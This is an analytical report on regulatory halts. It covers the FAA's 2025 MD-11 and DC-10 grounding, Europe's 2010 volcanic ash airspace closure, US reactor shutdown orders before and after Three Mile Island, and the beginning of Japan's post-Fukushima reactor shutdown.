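Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, was the first to call for a halt, advising the three airlines operating the MD-11 on 7 November to stop flying it while its engineers did more analysis. UPS stopped immediately, although the MD-11 made up about 9% of its fleet, according to the company's statement in Air Cargo News. FedEx also stopped, although the accident aircraft was not its own. The FAA issued its order the next day, according to OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025).

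On 14 November the FAA extended the ban to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernised DC-10, because their pylons were similar. The order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), covered 167 aircraft on the US register, many of which were not flying. ch-aviation counted seven active DC-10s in the country, four of them belonging to the aerial firefighting company 10 Tanker.

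The FAA based both directives on a finding that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, yet it acknowledged that it did not know why the engine had come off. Four days after the crash, it inferred a shared fault from the kind of failure alone, whereas in March 2019 it had waited for data linking two crashes. The evidence was better in 2025, since an engine coming off the wing clearly showed a structural failure. Still, the MD-11 order shows that the FAA can meet the legal test for an airworthiness directive quickly.

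Airlines could fly the MD-11 again after inspecting and repairing each aircraft by a method that an FAA manager had approved, but at first no such method existed. Investigators found fatigue cracks in a bearing in the left pylon's rear mount, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. Boeing then drew up a protocol, which the FAA approved in early May 2026, six months after the crash. FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reported that airlines had to replace a structural component before flying. Weeks before the approval, McGarvey (2026), a member of Congress from Kentucky, had urged the FAA to ground the type permanently.

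UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights*, without waiting to find out what the repair would be. FedEx kept most of its own and had the majority back in service by 30 September. By early December it was using 24 of 28, with an average age of 33 years, as *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026) reported. FedEx wants to retire them by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). About a week before FedEx ordered the 16 Boeing jets, one of its MD-11s ran off the end of a runway in Miami, and the NTSB is investigating.

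Both companies faced the same ban without knowing what repair would be required, but only one returned its aircraft to service. An airline with an old fleet and no date for its return may find it cheaper to give up the aircraft, so a halt that the regulator calls interim can be permanent for some operators.

### When operators stop first

In the 787, MAX 9 and MD-11 cases, all four airlines that had suffered the failures stopped flying the model before the FAA told them to. They had the most to lose from a second failure, because a court or a newspaper would ask why they had kept flying after a warning on their own aircraft. The cost of grounding seems to matter less than one might expect. The MD-11 was a small part of UPS's fleet, but All Nippon grounded its 787s even though it flew more of them than any other airline.

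The manufacturer's attitude probably matters more for operators that have had no accident. FedEx stopped flying its MD-11s after Boeing advised it to. In 1979 McDonnell Douglas insisted that the DC-10 was sound, and US airlines kept flying it until the suspension. In 2019 Boeing defended the MAX for three days, and US airlines kept it in service until the FAA acted. An airline that ignores a manufacturer's warning takes on a legal risk that it doesn't face when the manufacturer vouches for the aircraft.

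These examples provide little evidence of how long a voluntary stop would last. In each case, regulators issued a binding order within about a day, and the airlines may have expected one. Stopping a few hours early costs an airline little money and makes it look responsible.

Advice has worked less well when there has been no recent crash. McDonnell Douglas engineers advised American against its forklift method, but American adopted it anyway. Boeing sent MD-11 operators a letter about the pylon bearing long before the Louisville crash. UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have caught the problem, according to Associated Press' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026). UPS blames Boeing's guidance for that decision, according to Betz's *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026). UPS's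 claim has some support, since the NTSB noted that the letter did not forbid replacing a worn bearing with another of the same type. A directive would have required the inspections however UPS interpreted the letter.

### What a binding order adds

Boeing had sent its advice only to the three MD-11 airlines, but the FAA's order also covered the companies flying DC-10s with similar pylons.

The directive also took away the airlines' choice of when to restart. UPS had described its own grounding as temporary and could have ended it at any time. Under the directive, it needed an FAA-approved repair method before it could resume flights, and it needed the agency's permission even to fly an empty aircraft to a repair base.

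A grounding order also protects a cautious airline from losing business to its competitors. If FedEx alone had stopped flying its MD-11s on Boeing's advice, a rival could have kept flying its own and taken some of FedEx's freight. That would hardly have mattered over a weekend, but over the six months the repair took, it would have given FedEx a strong reason to resume flights early.

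## The closure of European airspace over volcanic ash in 2010

In April 2010, as ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted south-east, European authorities stopped most flights in northern Europe, though no aircraft had crashed. They were following an existing rule. According to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was to avoid volcanic ash "regardless of ash concentration". The authorities therefore did not have to decide first whether the evidence justified a halt, whereas the FAA did before it grounded the 737 MAX. They abandoned the rule within a week.

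### A limit of zero

The rule grew out of incidents in which ash had stopped every engine on an aircraft. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into an ash cloud south-east of Jakarta, lost all four engines and glided from 37,000 feet to 13,500 before the pilot could restart them. In December 1989 a KLM 747 approaching Anchorage also lost all four engines and dropped 14,000 feet. Theresa Villiers, a British transport minister, described both incidents to MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate*, 2010). Large jet engines get hot enough to melt most volcanic ash, which can then coat the parts inside.

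ICAO and the World Meteorological Organization set up a volcano warning system in 1987, according to *Nature's Wrath*, a 2010 issue of ICAO's journal. Nine advisory centres now track ash clouds and forecast where they will go. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, runs the one in London, which covers the north Atlantic.

Avoiding all ash caused little disruption in most places where volcanoes affected flights, because traffic was light and pilots could go around, so nobody had to find out how much ash an engine could tolerate. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (2010) reported that the industry had documented more than 126 encounters with ash since 1935. None had ended in a crash, but about 70% fell between 2 and 4 on a severity scale where 0 means no notable damage and 5 means a crash. Ash was clearly dangerous, but these encounters did not establish a safe concentration.

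According to the *COV6 Ash Forum Summary*, the record of a volcanologists' discussion, scientists had repeatedly asked airlines and manufacturers what concentration of ash was safe, including at meetings in Paris in 2008 and in Chile in March 2010. ICAO's own volcano group met from 15 to 19 March 2010 and agreed to do more work on a "safe" concentration. Eyjafjallajökull began erupting on 20 March.

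The manufacturers probably had little reason to hurry to name an ash limit above zero, because people would have blamed them for any engine that failed below it. Few airlines took much interest either, according to the aviation magazine Wings. The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs* reported that the British government had been warned about an Icelandic eruption but dropped it from its assessment of major risks in 2009.

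### How a forecast closed the airspace

The first eruption produced little ash. On 14 April a second one began under 200 to 300 metres of ice. Meltwater shattered the magma into unusually fine particles, which the jet stream carried towards Europe. The Met Office used a computer model and data on the volcano's output to predict where the wind would take the ash.

The cloud reached Scotland early on 15 April. NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, announced that it would not serve commercial flights in the affected airspace from midday. The CAA then issued a notice supporting the decision. NATS could stop these flights without finding a fault in any aircraft or serving an order on any airline, because airliners cannot use controlled airspace without clearance. Ireland, Norway, Sweden and Belgium also closed all their airspace at various times that day, and airlines cancelled at least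 4,000 flights, according to AIN's *Volcanic Ash Disrupts Flights in Europe* (2010).

Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights over seven days. At the peak, on 18 and 19 April, the closures grounded just under 30% of the world's scheduled passenger capacity, according to *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), a briefing from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). The European Commission estimated that 10 million passengers could not travel.

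IATA put the airlines' lost revenue at $1.7 billion, including about $400 million a day at the worst point. Airlines had an interest in a high figure because they were asking governments for financial help at the time, though IATA called its estimate conservative. The estimate left out hotels and meals for stranded passengers, but it also did not subtract the airlines' savings on fuel, which were perhaps $110 million a day at the peak. *The Economic Impact of Air Travel Restrictions* (2010), a study by Oxford Economics for the aircraft maker Airbus, estimated that the first week reduced global GDP by about $4.7 billion.

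### Renegotiating the limit

On Friday 16 April, the second day of the closure, the CAA started looking for a different limit. It set up conference calls with almost 100 organisations to ask whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly denser ash. The CAA (2010) explained during the closure that the restrictions were based on the engine makers' guidance that engines should avoid all ash, so it needed the engine makers most. On Sunday they asked for more data before they would agree to anything.

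Meanwhile, Lufthansa and Air Berlin made their own test flights, and British Airways flew a 747 through the cloud. Machinery's *Out of the ashes* reports that detailed analysis of the 747's engines found no deterioration in performance. The CAA also describes how empty commercial jets followed aircraft that carried instruments, and engineers examined the engines before and after each flight.

European transport ministers met on Monday 19 April and agreed to divide airspace into three bands according to the density of the ash. IATA's spokesman, Steve Lott, asked why this had taken five days. Not all the engine makers had yet agreed to a new tolerance level. On Tuesday the CAA's board held an emergency meeting at 5:30 p.m. and adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. British airspace reopened at 10 p.m. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the new limit. Airlines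 flying through ash below the limit had to carry out extra inspections. By Wednesday European traffic was back to about 80% of normal, according to EUROCONTROL (2010), which coordinates air traffic across the continent.

The limit of 2 milligrams also closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland between 3 and 5 May, when ash exceeded it. On 17 May the CAA created a new zone for ash between 2 and 4 milligrams, where airlines could fly for a limited time if they submitted a safety case that their aircraft and engine manufacturers had agreed to.

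Villiers told MPs that the maximum had risen 20-fold since the start of the crisis. The new maximum was 4 milligrams, so the limit of "zero" had in practice been about 0.2 milligrams. Forecasters use that concentration to mark ash that satellites can detect, so the original rule seems to have depended more on what they could map than on how much ash an engine could withstand.

The volcanologists' summary attributes the relaxation to the test flights and "the pressure of the airlines". In a statement about the reopening, the CAA's chief executive denied that airlines or Europe had forced the agency to act. He said it had taken the lead and had done in 96 hours work that often takes years. The CAA convened the first calls on the second day, which supports his claim that it led. But the speed of the work is a sign of pressure, because scientists had been asking for a safe concentration for years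 and the manufacturers agreed to one only after most of northern Europe had stopped flying.

### The evidence for 2 milligrams

According to AIN (2010), the CAA said it based its limits on taking apart engines that had been through ash. The test flights added less evidence than their publicity suggested, because their instruments had recorded only low levels of contamination. The flights were evidence that thin ash did little immediate harm, but they could not show what would happen at 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

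Rory Clarkson of the engine maker Rolls-Royce later described how provisional the figure had been. A chart of engine damage presented by Rolls-Royce (2016) labels 2 milligrams "A number agreed in 2010". In *Volcanic Ash and Aviation*, Clarkson (2017) wrote that regulators had adopted the new concepts before anyone understood them in depth, and that people had assumed ash became visible at about 2 milligrams. An ICAO task force found in 2011 that in good light ash starts to become visible somewhere between 0.01 and 10 milligrams.

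The number has nonetheless held up fairly well. By 2017 Rolls-Royce had concluded that damage depends on the dose, which is the ash concentration multiplied by the exposure time. For its Trent and RB211 engines, it found no significant loss of safety up to 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre, equivalent to two hours at 2 milligrams per cubic metre (0.002 grams × 7,200 seconds = 14.4) or one hour at 4 milligrams. The time restriction in the May 2010 rules was therefore sensible.

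The April limit, however, restricted only the concentration of ash. An aircraft that spent five hours in ash at 1.9 milligrams per cubic metre would have stayed within the limit while taking in more than twice the dose that Rolls-Royce can vouch for. Clarkson's figures also refer to the ash actually present, whereas the authorities opened and closed airspace based on forecasts.

The reopening barely tested the new limit, because the volcano had become less dangerous by then. Ash production fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after 18 April, and the supply of very fine ash had stopped by about 20 April. Some ash was still blowing towards Britain when the CAA changed the rules, according to the Met Office (2010). But much of the disruption might have ended within days without the rule change.

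### Was the closure excessive?

*Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known scientific defence of the closure. It compared ash that fell on 15 April, at the start of the explosive phase, with ash from 27 April, after meltwater had stopped entering the crater. Particles smaller than 10 micrometres made up at least 20% of the early ash by mass, but less than 2% of the later ash. The early particles were sharp, even after two weeks of stirring in water, and harder than an aircraft's windows and aluminium. The volcanic glass melted completely at 1,147°C, well below the 1,500 to 2,000°C the paper gives for a jet engine.

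Gislason and colleagues concluded that concerns for air transport were "well grounded". *Novel ash analysis validates volcano no-fly zones* (2011), the University of Copenhagen's announcement of their study, said the authorities had "certainly made the right decision".

The study established that the ash could damage an aircraft, but whether it would have done so also depends on how much ash was in the air. Gislason and colleagues considered concentration when they assessed the risk to human health. They noted that the plume had thinned by the time it reached Europe, and that people would have faced a real risk only after long exposure to higher concentrations. They did not make the same assessment for engines. If the ash over much of Europe was that thin, the sharpness of its particles alone would not justify closing the airspace.

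MPs later questioned Andrew Adonis, transport secretary during the closure, about the wide disagreement between British Airways and the CAA over how to respond. He thought it reasonable for airlines to say publicly that flying was safe. He blamed the lack of a prepared response, and considered preparing one the regulator's job, according to SASIG (2010). ICAO's secretary general, Raymond Benjamin, defended the closure as the most responsible option, given how little data governments had. According to ICAO's journal, the restrictions covered such large areas because nobody had agreed on a safe ash concentration.

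A rough calculation indicates how dangerous the ash had to be for the closure to make sense. IATA's $1.7 billion spread over 100,000 flights comes to about $17,000 a flight. If losing an aircraft with 150 people on board counts as a loss of $1 billion, cancelling a flight is worthwhile when the chance of losing the aircraft is above about 1 in 60,000. Counting the passengers' own losses would raise that threshold.

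Closing the airspace at first was reasonable because on 15 April nobody could show that the risk was lower than this. A few uneventful test flights could not show it either. To rule out a risk that small, regulators needed to understand how ash damages engines, and the industry had not done most of that work.

### Fixed triggers

The ash rule initially worked as a fixed trigger should. Controllers stopped flights within hours of the ash reaching Britain, before any accident and without first having to prove the cloud was dangerous. No official had to take personal responsibility for choosing the most expensive option.

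But nobody had tied the threshold to measured harm. Once the closure became expensive, the threshold's defenders could point to the engine failures of 1982 and 1989, but not to evidence of how half a milligram of ash would affect an engine. Regulators had to set a new limit during the emergency, using data from airlines that were losing money every day and advice from manufacturers whose customers wanted to fly. Even after the eruption had stopped, Villiers told MPs that officials were working with manufacturers towards "a further increase in safe ash tolerance levels", which assumed, before the research was complete, that engines could safely tolerate more ash.

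If the original limit had come from engine tests, airlines would still have objected, but they would have needed contrary measurements to change it. Later history gives this some support. The CAA came to think a significant further increase was unlikely in the short to medium term, and in 2017 the European contingency plan still used 2 and 4 milligrams as its boundaries. However, no closure on the scale of 2010 has tested these limits since. When the Icelandic volcano Grímsvötn erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled hundreds of flights over Britain and several German airports closed for a few hours, according to Lekic (2011), in *Eurocontrol*, but the disruption lasted only a few days.

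Since 2012, ICAO guidance has let airlines, rather than regulators, decide whether to fly where forecasters expect ash, using a risk assessment that their national regulator has approved. European rules from 2015 also require makers of new engines to declare how susceptible the engines are to ash, though the rules do not set a minimum level of resistance. These declarations give regulators the information they lacked in April 2010.

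## US reactor shutdown orders before and after Three Mile Island

Unlike the controllers in the ash crisis, who applied an existing rule, American nuclear regulators in the 1970s had no rule for when a defect at one power station justified closing others. They shut groups of reactors twice in the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, once over small leaks in a pipe and once over a mistake in old calculations.

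### Pipe cracks at Dresden

The NRC took over from the Atomic Energy Commission on 19 January 1975. Nine days later the utility Commonwealth Edison telephoned to report five cracks right through the wall of a pipe at its Dresden 2 reactor in Illinois. The pipe was part of the core spray system, which cools the nuclear fuel in an emergency. Workers had removed the insulation for a routine inspection and noticed moisture seeping out. The longest crack was three-quarters of an inch long.

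Dresden 2 is a boiling-water reactor, in which water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine. On 30 January the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-01* (1975) gave the owners of all such reactors with operating licences 20 days to examine the welds in their core spray pipes and a sample of welds in other systems. The bulletin did not mention a shutdown, but workers cannot inspect pipes next to the reactor vessel while the reactor is running.

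In *A 50 Million Dollar Hairline Crack*, Devanney, a critic of the NRC, counts 23 reactors that had to shut and says none of the others had cracks. He assumes each lost ten days of output at 900 megawatts, or about 5 billion kilowatt-hours in all, which makes the $50 million in his title equal to one cent per kilowatt-hour. His description of a single crack too small to leak contradicts the bulletin.

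The NRC had evidence beyond this one pipe. Its predecessor had already ordered 21 of the country's 50 plants to shut for checks after cracks were found in at least three of them, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *21 Nuke Plants Closed*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 74-010A* (1974) recorded that in late 1974 Dresden 2 also had cracks in a different pipe, beside a weld that had passed an ultrasonic test in mid-September. A reactor could therefore have cracks even if it had recently passed inspection.

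### An error in adding up earthquake forces

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the same computer program for all five to check whether safety pipes would survive an earthquake.

An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once. The program calculated the load from each direction separately, then added the loads with their plus and minus signs, so opposing loads cancelled. If one component of the shaking produced a load of +4 units and another −3, the program recorded a total of 1. But the loads peak at different moments and their signs keep changing, so they can also reinforce each other. Engineers should either ignore the signs, which gives 7, or take the square root of the sum of the squares,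 which gives 5. Adding the loads with their signs is valid only in a much more complex analysis that calculates the forces from moment to moment.

The error came to light by accident when Stone & Webster corrected the weights of some valves at Beaver Valley, which the manufacturer's drawings had given wrongly, and found excessive stresses in nearby pipes. The plant's owner, Duquesne Light, reported this to the NRC on 26 October 1978. Two weeks later it said the report had been wrong. In December it conceded that two programs combined forces differently, but said the older method was acceptable. NRC inspectors kept telephoning for details, but learned how the program added forces only at a meeting on 8 March 1979. The NRC ordered the shutdown five days later.

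By then NRC staff had visited Stone & Webster's offices in Boston and seen early results from a corrected program, which showed several pipes exceeding their stress limits. Reactors have backup safety systems in case one fails, but an earthquake would shake them all at once, and Stone & Webster had checked them with the same faulty program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) gave this as the reason for not waiting. The owners had to recalculate the stresses and make any necessary modifications before restarting.

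The plants had not broken any specific rule on how to combine earthquake forces. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that no official guidance on this existed when regulators originally reviewed the plants, and that firms used different methods.

### Complaints about the 1979 shutdown

Stone & Webster proposed running the plants at lower power, setting up an earthquake watch or adding staff. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, rejected all three in a letter to Congress (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). Lower power would not reduce the temperature or pressure in the pipes, nobody could forecast earthquakes, and extra staff could do little to prevent damage.

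In April, Al Kenneke, who ran the NRC's policy evaluation office, collected the owners' figures for the cost of replacement electricity. *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979) lists costs from about $160,000 a day at Beaver Valley to $450,000 at Maine Yankee. The total was roughly $1.4 million a day, counting only one of the Surry reactors. Oil was scarce that year, and federal energy officials expected the country to burn more of it to make up the loss, equivalent to about 92,000 barrels a day for the same four reactors.

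Kenneke also wrote that neither the owners nor NRC staff were weighing the risk of an earthquake against these costs. His figures allow a rough comparison. NRC seismologists expected that, about once every 200 to 400 years, each site would have an earthquake of the size a plant should be able to withstand. Taking 300 years as the average, the chance of such an earthquake at one of the four sites was about 1 in 27,000 a day. At $1.4 million a day, the shutdown was worthwhile only if the earthquake would have caused at least nearly $40 billion of harm on average. The clean-up at Three Mile Island eventually cost about $1 billion. The length of the shutdown doesn't change the comparison, because the cost and the risk both accumulate daily.

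By this measure, the critics have a good case, and the NRC staff's belief that other design assumptions were very cautious strengthens it. Devanney's *Without Regard to Economic and Social* emphasizes the lost power, but puts the design loads at only a third to a sixth of what they should have been. However, the NRC could not estimate how many pipes would fail until engineers had redone the calculations, and its regulations required plants to withstand earthquakes regardless of cost. As a compromise, Kenneke suggested letting the plants restart once enough of the new calculations had found no problems.

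The engineers in Boston had more than 200 computer runs to redo and check, and the work went more slowly than hoped. In Kenneke's best case, Maine Yankee would restart at the end of April and the last of the plants in early June. Those dates proved too early, and some of the plants stayed shut into the summer.

The terms for restarting may have discouraged repairs. When a pipe failed the new test, the owners usually commissioned more detailed calculations instead of strengthening it. Kenneke thought they feared that new hardware would count as a change to the plant and require a public hearing before restart. So the quickest way to restart was to show that a pipe needed no repair, even where a new support might have been cheap.

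### The other Babcock & Wilcox reactors

On 28 March 1979, 15 days after the NRC's order, the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactivity, and the release had a negligible effect on physical health.

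Babcock & Wilcox had designed nine of the country's licensed reactors, including this one. These reactors' steam generators held relatively little water, so operators had less time to respond if the supply failed. There had also been a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the plant was running at low power and escaped damage.

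On 1 April 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other reactor owners in *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* that parts of the accident appeared to apply to all operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors. But a spokesman said that month that the agency was not considering any shutdowns, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Sees Need for*.

Within weeks of the accident, NRC staff had negotiated shutdowns with reactor owners. On 7 May the commissioners voted 5–0 for orders confirming the agreements for Rancho Seco in California and the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina. The owners had to make the backup water supply to the steam generators more reliable and set the reactors to shut down automatically if the main supply failed. Each owner also had to analyse small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island, write new instructions for handling them and retrain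 its operators on a simulator.

The owners could restart once they had completed this work. One commissioner, Peter Bradford, would have preferred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to vote again first, according to the agency secretary's record (Chilk, 1979, *Affirmation Session*). Three days later petitioners asked the commissioners to reconsider, because the order had left Oconee 1 and 2 running while the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut at once (Chilk, 1979, correspondence). On 27 June, seven weeks after the order, the Commission allowed Rancho Seco to resume operation. Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor did not restart until 1985.

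Agreeing the terms in advance spared the NRC a legal fight, but the owners were negotiating just after a partial meltdown. In July 1983, without the pressure of a recent accident, the NRC repeatedly asked five owners to shut down their reactors voluntarily so it could inspect the cooling pipes for cracks. All five refused, according to an anonymous source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close*, and the NRC then ordered them to shut down within 30 days.

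### Withholding licences

The NRC also stopped licensing new reactors after Three Mile Island while it decided what to require of them. It did not need an emergency finding to do this. It issued its next licence in February 1980, for low-power testing only, and did not allow a new plant to run at full power until that August, 17 months after the accident.

Congress considered going further. In May 1979 the House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 for a six-month moratorium on construction permits, and the Speaker said he would be "very surprised" if it did not pass, according to Papers Past's *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*. But in July the Senate rejected a similar proposal by 57 votes to 34, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Power* (1979).

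President Carter had meanwhile appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The commissioners considered several proposals to halt construction permits. One would have withheld permits until Congress and the president had time to consider the commission's report and other inquiries. It needed seven votes and failed with six, including Kemeny's. Four members voted against it and two abstained.

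Another proposal, to refuse permits for plants near large populations, won six of nine votes and also fell one vote short of passing. Eight of the 12 members supported at least one version, but they could not agree on the criteria. Their separate statements appear in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1980).

Russell Peterson, one of the six, urged Congress to adopt both proposals anyway. He accused a minority of colleagues of holding the same belief in nuclear safety that the commission had criticised in the industry. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer, wrote that the commission had rejected a moratorium by 8 votes to 4. He was probably referring to a separate vote on a stronger version, which Kemeny says four members supported.

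Pigford's better argument was that the commission lacked the evidence to justify a halt across the industry, because it had studied one accident and had hardly questioned the companies that ran other plants. It also had not estimated what a delay would cost. He added that the safety equipment had worked and that the accident would have been minor without the human errors. But those errors were a reason to look beyond Babcock & Wilcox, because other companies trained their operators under the same regulator. Pigford himself complained that many people had failed to act on earlier experience at other reactors.

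After the report appeared, the House rejected a six-month moratorium on nuclear construction by 254 votes to 135. The vote was partly symbolic because the NRC had paused licensing on its own, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979). The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings* (1979) reported that a majority of respondents to an Associated Press-NBC News poll wanted construction to stop until the government could assure public safety.

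### Orders with deadlines after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC left American reactors running. In July an NRC staff task force concluded that continued operation posed no imminent risk. It considered a similar sequence of events unlikely in the United States and noted that plants already had emergency measures.

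On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. It told all reactor owners to arrange equipment and procedures for keeping fuel cool during a long loss of power, and to install better water-level gauges in the pools that hold spent fuel. It also required reliable vents on 31 boiling-water reactors with either of two related containment designs, one of which was used at Fukushima. Owners generally had to comply within two refuelling outages of submitting their plans, or by the end of 2016 if that came sooner.

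The NRC classed the cooling equipment and the vents as necessary for adequate protection of the public, so it did not have to show that their benefits exceeded their costs. Critics could fairly ask why reactors without adequate protection should operate for more than four years. The NRC answered that the new measures dealt with rare events beyond those the plants' licences required them to withstand, and that existing safeguards were enough in the meantime. Environmental groups asked the agency to suspend licensing while it studied the Fukushima accident, and it refused. In February 2012 its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against licences for two new reactors in Georgia because they did not require the owner to make the post-Fukushima changes before operating.

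In 2010 the NRC found that earthquakes might shake some plants in the central and eastern United States harder than their designers had assumed. In late March 2011 it named 27 reactors for priority reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service, but let them keep running. That August an earthquake in Virginia forced the North Anna plant to shut down temporarily.

The risk may have been no smaller than in 1979, but the legal position differed. Stone & Webster's program had cast doubt on whether five plants met the earthquake standard in their own licences, whereas the newer research suggested that the standard itself might be too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists still accused the NRC of inconsistency in its *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019). It listed Beaver Valley, Maine Yankee and Surry among plants that had closed until their owners fixed earthquake problems, and objected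 that Diablo Canyon in California kept operating with similar problems unresolved.

### Deciding which reactors share a fault

Regulators usually assume that reactors in the same design family, those with the same relevant equipment or engineering, share faults. The relevant family depends on what has gone wrong. The five plants that shut in March 1979 had reactors from three different companies but had Stone & Webster's program in common, so a halt based on the make of reactor would have missed some of them and needlessly stopped plants without the fault.

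A regulator can correctly identify what the affected plants have in common and still underestimate how many there are. In April 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* extended the search for the adding-up error beyond Stone & Webster's plants. Hendrie reported in June that about two dozen plants had used some form of the method, half of them extensively. The NRC had ordered the earlier shutdowns when it knew less about how common the error was. Hendrie now described plans for the plants' owners to recheck the calculations and upgrade equipment where necessary, but no further shutdowns.

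Boiling-water reactors had a common weakness in their pipes, though a single round of inspections in 1975 could not confirm it or rule it out. Those inspections at first seemed to show that regulators had grouped too many reactors together. But by July 1983 inspectors had found potentially dangerous cracking at 11 or more other reactors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. Some of the cracks ran all the way around large cooling pipes and halfway through the metal.

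Regulators can also use a design family to decide which plants to inspect first. In 2001, after Oconee's owner found cracks around the openings in a reactor lid, the NRC asked the owners of the plants most likely to have the same problem to inspect their lids by the end of the year. The owner of one, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. When workers examined the lid, they found that acid in the cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the water. According to Grist, the NRC then told the operators of nearly 70 plants to report within days whether their reactors were safe to keep running.

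## Japan's nationwide reactor shutdown and its new nuclear regulator

None of Japan's reactors was running 14 months after the Fukushima accident, although no Japanese authority ever ordered them to stop as a group. The halt resulted from a request to one company, a routine inspection schedule and local politicians' reluctance to let stopped reactors restart. In 1979, by contrast, the NRC closed American reactors through written orders that named each plant. After Fukushima, Germany shut its oldest reactors within days, while the NRC left American ones open.

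Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered automatic shutdowns at 11 of them. The tsunami then led to the meltdowns at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. On 30 March the regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told all plant owners to add mobile generators and pumps. It let undamaged reactors keep running while the owners did this.

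### A request to Chubu Electric

On 6 May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that he had asked Chubu Electric, the utility serving the Nagoya region, to stop every reactor at Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant. Two reactors were running, and a third was already out of service for inspection. Kan cited a government estimate that the area had an 87% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 within 30 years. He wanted the plant closed until Chubu had built a seawall and taken other protective measures.

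If the chance is the same every year, an 87% chance over 30 years is about 6.6% a year, or one such earthquake every 15 years on average. The NRC's seismologists had expected a design-size earthquake only once every 200 to 400 years at the plants the agency closed in 1979. An earthquake would not necessarily damage a reactor. Chubu had always maintained that Hamaoka could withstand the predicted earthquake, and the government had accepted this until the accident.

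When a reporter asked Kan what legal basis he had, he replied, "I have simply made a request," according to the Prime Minister's Office transcript. He said he would keep trying to persuade Chubu if it refused. Legal experts said a prime minister had no authority to stop a power plant, The Independent reported, but SHINE's *Japan reactor shutdown decision delayed* called the request "a virtual order".

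Chubu Electric's board met on Saturday 7 May without reaching a decision, then agreed on Monday 9 May to shut the Hamaoka plant, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011). Toyota, Honda and Suzuki had factories in the region and faced a tight power supply that summer. CNIC, an anti-nuclear group, recorded that the reactors shut down one after another from 13 May.

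Chubu probably had little choice. The request came through the economy ministry, which also approved its electricity prices and included the nuclear regulator. If Chubu had refused and the earthquake had come, people would have blamed it even though the law allowed it to refuse. A request also suited the government because it left Chubu and its shareholders no order to challenge in court.

The earthquake Kan warned of has not happened. But at the odds he quoted, the chance of 15 years passing without it was more than one in three, so its absence is poor evidence that he was wrong.

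### How the other reactors stopped

Kan called Hamaoka unique, and three days later his chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, said the request did not reflect a change in nuclear policy. Reactors elsewhere kept running. But Japanese law required owners to stop each reactor for inspection at least every 13 months, and World Nuclear Association's *Japan* describes reactors going offline one after another as their maintenance came due.

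Before 2011, restarting a reactor after an inspection was routine. The law required only the regulator's approval, but utilities had also signed safety agreements with the prefectures and towns around their plants, and by custom they did not restart a reactor against the governor's wishes. After the Fukushima accident, governors withheld their consent, so reactors kept shutting down for inspections and hardly any restarted.

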